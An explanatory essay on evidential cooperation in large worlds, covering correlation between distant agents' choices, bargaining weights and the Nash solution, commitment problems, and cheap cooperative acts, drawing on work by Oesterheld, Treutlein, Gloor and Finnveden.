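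The most direct evidence would come from people who have studied the argument for cooperation. Researchers could ask them what they value, offer them a real choice between helping their own cause and giving a larger benefit to someone else's, and see whether people who want to reduce suffering and people who love art accept the trade at different rates and for different reasons. If both groups gave the same general reason, their specific reasons would look less important. Oesterheld thinks too few people reason this way today to form a representative sample, so any result would be tentative.

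Asking the same people again on another day would test whether decisions are as fragile as Buhler supposes. If Alice often reversed her decision between Monday and Friday, that would support his view that even her own past and future selves may not be linked to her. Any correlation with strangers would presumably be weaker. If she rarely reversed it, researchers could compare how often strangers who share her values agree with her with how often strangers with other values do. They would have to count agents directly, since the example of the 200 people shows that a weak overall association can occur alongside a very lopsided ratio.

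Everyone in such a study would come from the same planet, so it could only partly separate the effect of values from the effect of shared upbringing. Studying how evolution and culture produce values, and whether the same pressures also shape how agents reason about one another, would be more relevant to strangers. It would also avoid a problem with collecting people's choices. If the suffering reducer learned exactly what the art lovers had decided, *C*(different) would fall to zero, while her choice would still be evidence about what agents who share her values choose, so she would have no reason left to cooperate.

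## Choosing what to give up, and for whom

Even if the suffering reducer is satisfied that her choice correlates strongly enough with the art lovers' choices, she still has to pick an act. The recipients of Hofstadter's letter had two moves and knew which one helped the others, but in a large universe she isn't told which acts help. She could set up the art-making society, abandon a project that many distant agents would hate, or spend a year working out what they want. The art lovers have different options, and it isn't obvious which of theirs correspond to which of hers.

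Her choice is better evidence about another agent's choice when the two choices are more alike. If she gives up 1 unit to produce 100, she learns something about agents who are offered exchanges at about that rate. She learns much less about an art lover who can relieve only 3 units of suffering for each unit of art given up, because many agents who would accept 100 to 1 would refuse 3 to 1. A correlation that seemed strong enough when the choice was described only as "cooperating" can therefore turn out weaker once each agent considers her actual options.

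*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (Gloor, 2018) lists many such differences. (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, the old name for ECL.) Agents differ in how common their values are, how easily others can serve them, how much they know about other agents and how far they would have to change their plans. If an agent cooperates partly because of one of these facts, her decision is weaker evidence of what agents in a different situation will decide.

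Gloor illustrates the danger with two invented groups. Straightforwardists want what most cooperators want, while Complicatedists have unusual aims that are hard to serve. A Straightforwardist might decide to support whatever is popular without much thought, expecting everyone else to do the same. But thinking crudely appeals to her because it favours her side, a reason Complicatedists don't share. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", or following a different rule from the one you think you are following. The Straightforwardist exempts herself as Dennis does, but without noticing.

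A Complicatedist can also go wrong by working on popular causes and trusting that somebody better placed will look after hers. If even she never looks for chances to help people with rare values, she has little reason to expect that others will.

### One sum for everyone

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions:

*W* = *w*₁ × *U*₁ + *w*₂ × *U*₂ + …

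Here *U*₁ is the first cooperator's utility, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. Each agent does whatever raises *W* most in her own circumstances. One may build concert halls and another may cure diseases, but both are doing the same thing in the sense that both are maximizing *W*.

Everyone has to use the same weights, or they will miss exchanges that would benefit them all. Suppose the suffering reducer could give up 1 more unit of relief to produce 3 units of art, while the art lover could turn 1 unit of art into 1 unit of relief. If the suffering reducer gives up 1 more unit of relief and the art lover gives up 2 units of art, there is 1 more unit of each overall. Treutlein proves more generally that if any two agents maximise sums with different weights, some change would make at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. The proof assumes that utilities add up across agents and that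 each agent's options vary smoothly.

Choosing the weights is harder. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all of the art lover's utilities by ten doesn't change what she wants but makes her count ten times as much in the sum. Oesterheld wants weights that would give every cooperator the same gain if everyone used them. One method he suggests is to rescale each utility function by its variance, a measure of how widely its values spread across the possible outcomes.

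Treutlein objects that this can leave a cooperator worse off than if nobody had compromised. In his example, Alice can give up 1 unit so that Bob gains 3. Bob's only alternative to his favourite act would make Alice lose 3 units and Bob lose 1. Their utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so they get equal weight, and the sum is highest when Alice gives up her unit and Bob keeps to his favourite act. Alice then loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so she has no reason to join if she can predict this.

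He prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Changing the unit of one player's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so it can't change which outcome is selected. The solution also can't leave anyone worse off than they would have been without a deal.

For example, suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's goal has diminishing returns within each player's region, so *x* units spent on it in one region give him √(2*x*). Without a deal, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives her 11.3 and him 3.84. They would do the same if both maximised Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's,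 but here the weight of 1.92 follows from the Nash solution rather than being chosen in advance.

Distant agents never actually bargain, but Treutlein hopes the Nash solution could be a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The Nash solution follows from a few plausible requirements, one of which is that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, they should arrive at what they already had. He also notes that economists have written far more about it than about its main rival, though he admits this may only be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. That is weak evidence about what evolved minds elsewhere would find natural, and Treutlein leaves open whether "if I choose the Nash solution, others will too" is a justified inference.

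### Bargaining with agents one knows little about

Treutlein's full model, which he first wrote in 2018 and revised in 2023, allows for ignorance of who the others are. Each of *n* agents has a *type*, which covers her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type and has credences about everyone else's. When *n* is large, what she does in her own region hardly affects her total, and a joint plan benefits agents of her type if

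Σ P(another agent has type *t*) × gain from type *t* > P(another agent has her type) × loss from her type

The sum runs over all the other types. It resembles the earlier condition for cooperating in a large universe, but uses beliefs about how common each type is instead of the correlations. Treutlein also considers agents who may not reason this way, which would make their choices independent of hers. He shows that, in a large universe, doubting whether art lovers reason like her has the same effect as thinking there are fewer of them.

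How quickly the gains shrink depends on how fast returns diminish. Treutlein works through a case with two types of agents who each think their own type is more common. The middle column shows the gains from his formulas if value grows with the square root of the resources spent, as a percentage of what each type would have had without a deal. The last column assumes value grows with the logarithm of resources and each agent has a billion units.

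| Credence that another agent has the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Finnveden guesses that *C*(different) is one third of *C*(same). If the two sides are the same size, this puts the suffering reducer roughly in the 25% row. Whether her gain is then modest or large depends on her values, not on decision theory.

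To model beliefs about what others will choose, Treutlein extends Spohn's dependency equilibria to agents who don't know one another's types. His main result is that any joint plan is such an equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as when everyone pursues her own values. The Nash solution therefore qualifies, but so does almost any other favourable deal. The proof assigns beliefs under which anyone who departs from the plan expects all the others to go back to pursuing their own values. This shows that the suffering reducer could hold such beliefs without contradiction, but it doesn't answer the main objection, which was that she has no grounds for holding them.

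The model also assumes a finite number of agents who share the same prior beliefs, know that they do, and can commit themselves permanently. Treutlein calls the assumptions about shared beliefs unrealistic for humans. He adds that an agent can't neatly work out her conditional credences before choosing, because others' actions may depend on how she is disposed to respond to them. One reader of his draft gave this as a reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

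### A procedure, and a player it cannot satisfy

In Finnveden's exchanges between unequal players, the shared act was following a procedure that looks for a joint plan. To apply it, the suffering reducer considers everyone else who is deciding what to do and looks for a joint policy, which assigns an act to each of them. She wants a policy that meets these conditions:

1. She expects her values to do better if she follows it than if she simply pursues them. To check this, she estimates how much more likely others are to follow a similar procedure if she does.
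2. Every other participant expects the same, judging by her own estimates of the correlations.
3. The policy is easy to settle on. It should divide the gains fairly, for example, and leave no improvement that everyone would welcome.

If all the correlations are zero, everyone who follows the procedure pursues her own values. Otherwise, each person makes a sacrifice only where she expects to gain. The procedure doesn't refer to suffering, art or anyone's particular options, so Finnveden thinks one agent's decision to follow it could be quite analogous to another's. He worries about what happens when everyone is guessing wildly at everyone else's beliefs, and about whether a human's rough attempt at the procedure is evidence about more sophisticated agents.

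He also gives a game in which the procedure goes wrong. Three players, *i*, *j* and *k*, each have a button and can transfer money to one another.

| Button | Effect on *i* | Effect on *j* | Effect on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i*'s | −$1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| *j*'s | +$3 | −$1 | −$1 |
| *k*'s | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 |

If all three press, they have $3 between them. The procedure's baseline is a world where nobody cooperates and everyone has nothing, so the split must give each player something, such as $1 each. But *i* and *j* can get $2 each by pressing their own buttons and ignoring *k*, who then loses $2. Each can reason that if she deals only with the other, the other will probably do the same. No three-way deal can give *i* and *j* at least $2 each and leave *k* without a loss, because that would take at least $4.

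The procedure wrongly assumes that nobody cooperates if *k* stays out. A more realistic *k* would accept that *i* and *j* will press anyway. If she presses too, and this is evidence that they will each pay her 75 cents in compensation, she loses $1.50 instead of $2 and they get $2.25 each. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this into a general procedure, or whether *k* would be reasonable to believe it.

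Treutlein finds the same problem in his own model. In one of his examples, two players who can each get 5 by dealing only with each other would get 4.33 under the Nash solution, because it also includes a third player who gives them little. He proves that when utilities are additive, there is always some outcome that no group would want to abandon, as long as outsiders don't make threats. But in some games, every such outcome leaves somebody worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The suffering reducer therefore can't assume that a universe full of cooperators is good for her, since that depends partly on whether the others can get a better deal without her.

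### Helping someone who cannot return the favour

She also has to decide whose values to serve. Finnveden argues against choosing the agents whose choices hers is evidence about, even though she wants their help. In his circle of three, Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, and Alice did best by helping Carol.

Alice thinks she can influence Bob, so she wants him to reward whoever thinks they can influence him. She gets evidence that he does this by doing the same herself, which means rewarding Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice. Finnveden compares this to a market, where believing that one can influence someone is like wanting to buy that person's goods. A baker sells bread to people who want bread, even if she gets her shoes from someone else.

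The circle has to be closed for anyone in it to have a reason to pay. If Carol's choice were no evidence about Alice's, Carol would have no reason to pay anyone. Bob would know that she would keep her money whatever he did, so he would keep his, and Alice would have nothing to gain by paying Carol. An agent who believes she can influence the suffering reducer therefore has a claim on the suffering reducer's help only if a chain of such beliefs leads from the suffering reducer back to that agent.

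Oesterheld argues that cooperators should help agents who can do nothing for them, because the agents who can help them may be ones they cannot help. If a suffering reducer helps only those who can help her in return, her choice is evidence that others do the same, including agents who could have helped her but wanted nothing she could give.

### Committing to everyone's values at once

If agents made a single commitment to serve all cooperators' values, they would not need to match up particular acts. Advocates of this commitment assume that many agents would think of it, that those agents can really make it, and that their situations are similar enough when they do.

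Helping others at a favourable rate is probably a natural enough idea, since any agent who understands the argument for cooperation has already met it. Maximising a particular weighted sum is a much less natural idea. Agents who choose different bargaining solutions will waste some of the gains, and Treutlein lists how much as an open question. More agents will adopt a vaguer commitment, but it gives each of them less guidance about what to do.

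Keeping the commitment is harder. Treutlein assumes that agents either can bind themselves or never learn enough to change their minds. Although the suffering reducer will never learn what the art lovers chose, she will learn how much she gives up by keeping her commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that an intention binds anyone who has new evidence, and Gloor warns that illusory commitments reduce or even eliminate the expected gains. If the suffering reducer would keep her commitment only when the sacrifice is small, she should expect the same of others. The exchange could still work, because both sides would then give less, but it would be limited to small sacrifices.

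The agents' situations are also less alike than they seem, even before anyone knows the details. Gloor imagines two brothers sharing a pizza. If neither knew who would be hungrier, both could agree to give the hungrier one more. But if one already suspects he will be hungrier, he has more reason to agree than his brother does. Most agents can probably guess whether their values are common and easy to serve, and so whether a compromise would favour them. Gloor says even small asymmetries can break the link between their decisions. Weights that guarantee everyone a worthwhile gain would reduce this problem, but agents would have to agree on those weights without knowing one another's values.

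These doubts make it hard to defend a commitment to treat all cooperators' values as one's own, but they don't rule out a commitment to give up a little when it helps others a lot.

### Cheap acts that many would welcome

Gloor suggests that people who can't calculate a weighted sum should benefit other cooperators considerably when they lose little by it, and should not harm them for a small gain. With diminishing returns, even a small sacrifice can benefit others considerably. If returns follow a square root, an agent who spends 2% of her resources on the other side's values achieves about 1% less for her own, and the other side gets 14% of what it would get if she spent everything on it. If both sides are equally numerous and do this, the exchange is worthwhile as long as *C*(different) is more than about one fourteenth of *C*(same). If both gave half their resources, the ratio of *C*(different)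 to *C*(same) would have to exceed 0.41. If the ratio is one third, as Finnveden guesses, both sides do best by giving 10%.

Not knowing what distant agents want reduces the value of any gift to them, and Buhler thought it ruled out helping them at all. Gloor would start with values that exist on Earth, adjusting for historical accidents that made some of them more common here. Leaving out stranger values is a smaller loss than it seems, because every value system added to the compromise reduces the share that each receives. He suggests that people look for what they are unusually well placed to do, and perhaps spend an hour a month thinking about how to benefit a value system picked at random. He presents these ideas as what would follow from certain assumptions, and is not convinced that people should act on them.

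The safest acts serve one's own values and also happen to serve others'. But they require almost no sacrifice, so people already have ordinary reasons to do them. Gloor expects the largest gains from acts where a person helps others with something she doesn't value, which are also the acts where she loses most if she is wrong about the correlation.

Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. Someone can expect these to be good by many standards without being able to list the standards. Campaigning for one's own values looks less attractive, since it is evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

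Perhaps his most important recommendation is to make sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, because they would be much better than humans at finding out what distant agents want. Other advocates want developers to build AI systems that cooperate with agents who hold different values, whether or not the AIs share human values. Either plan would leave the hardest estimates to AI systems that are better able to make them. But a developer who makes an AI willing to sacrifice for distant agents has already assumed that correlation can be a reason to act. Treutlein also notes that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse.

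Some of the research on ECL took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. According to CLR's *Overview* of the subject, ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities."
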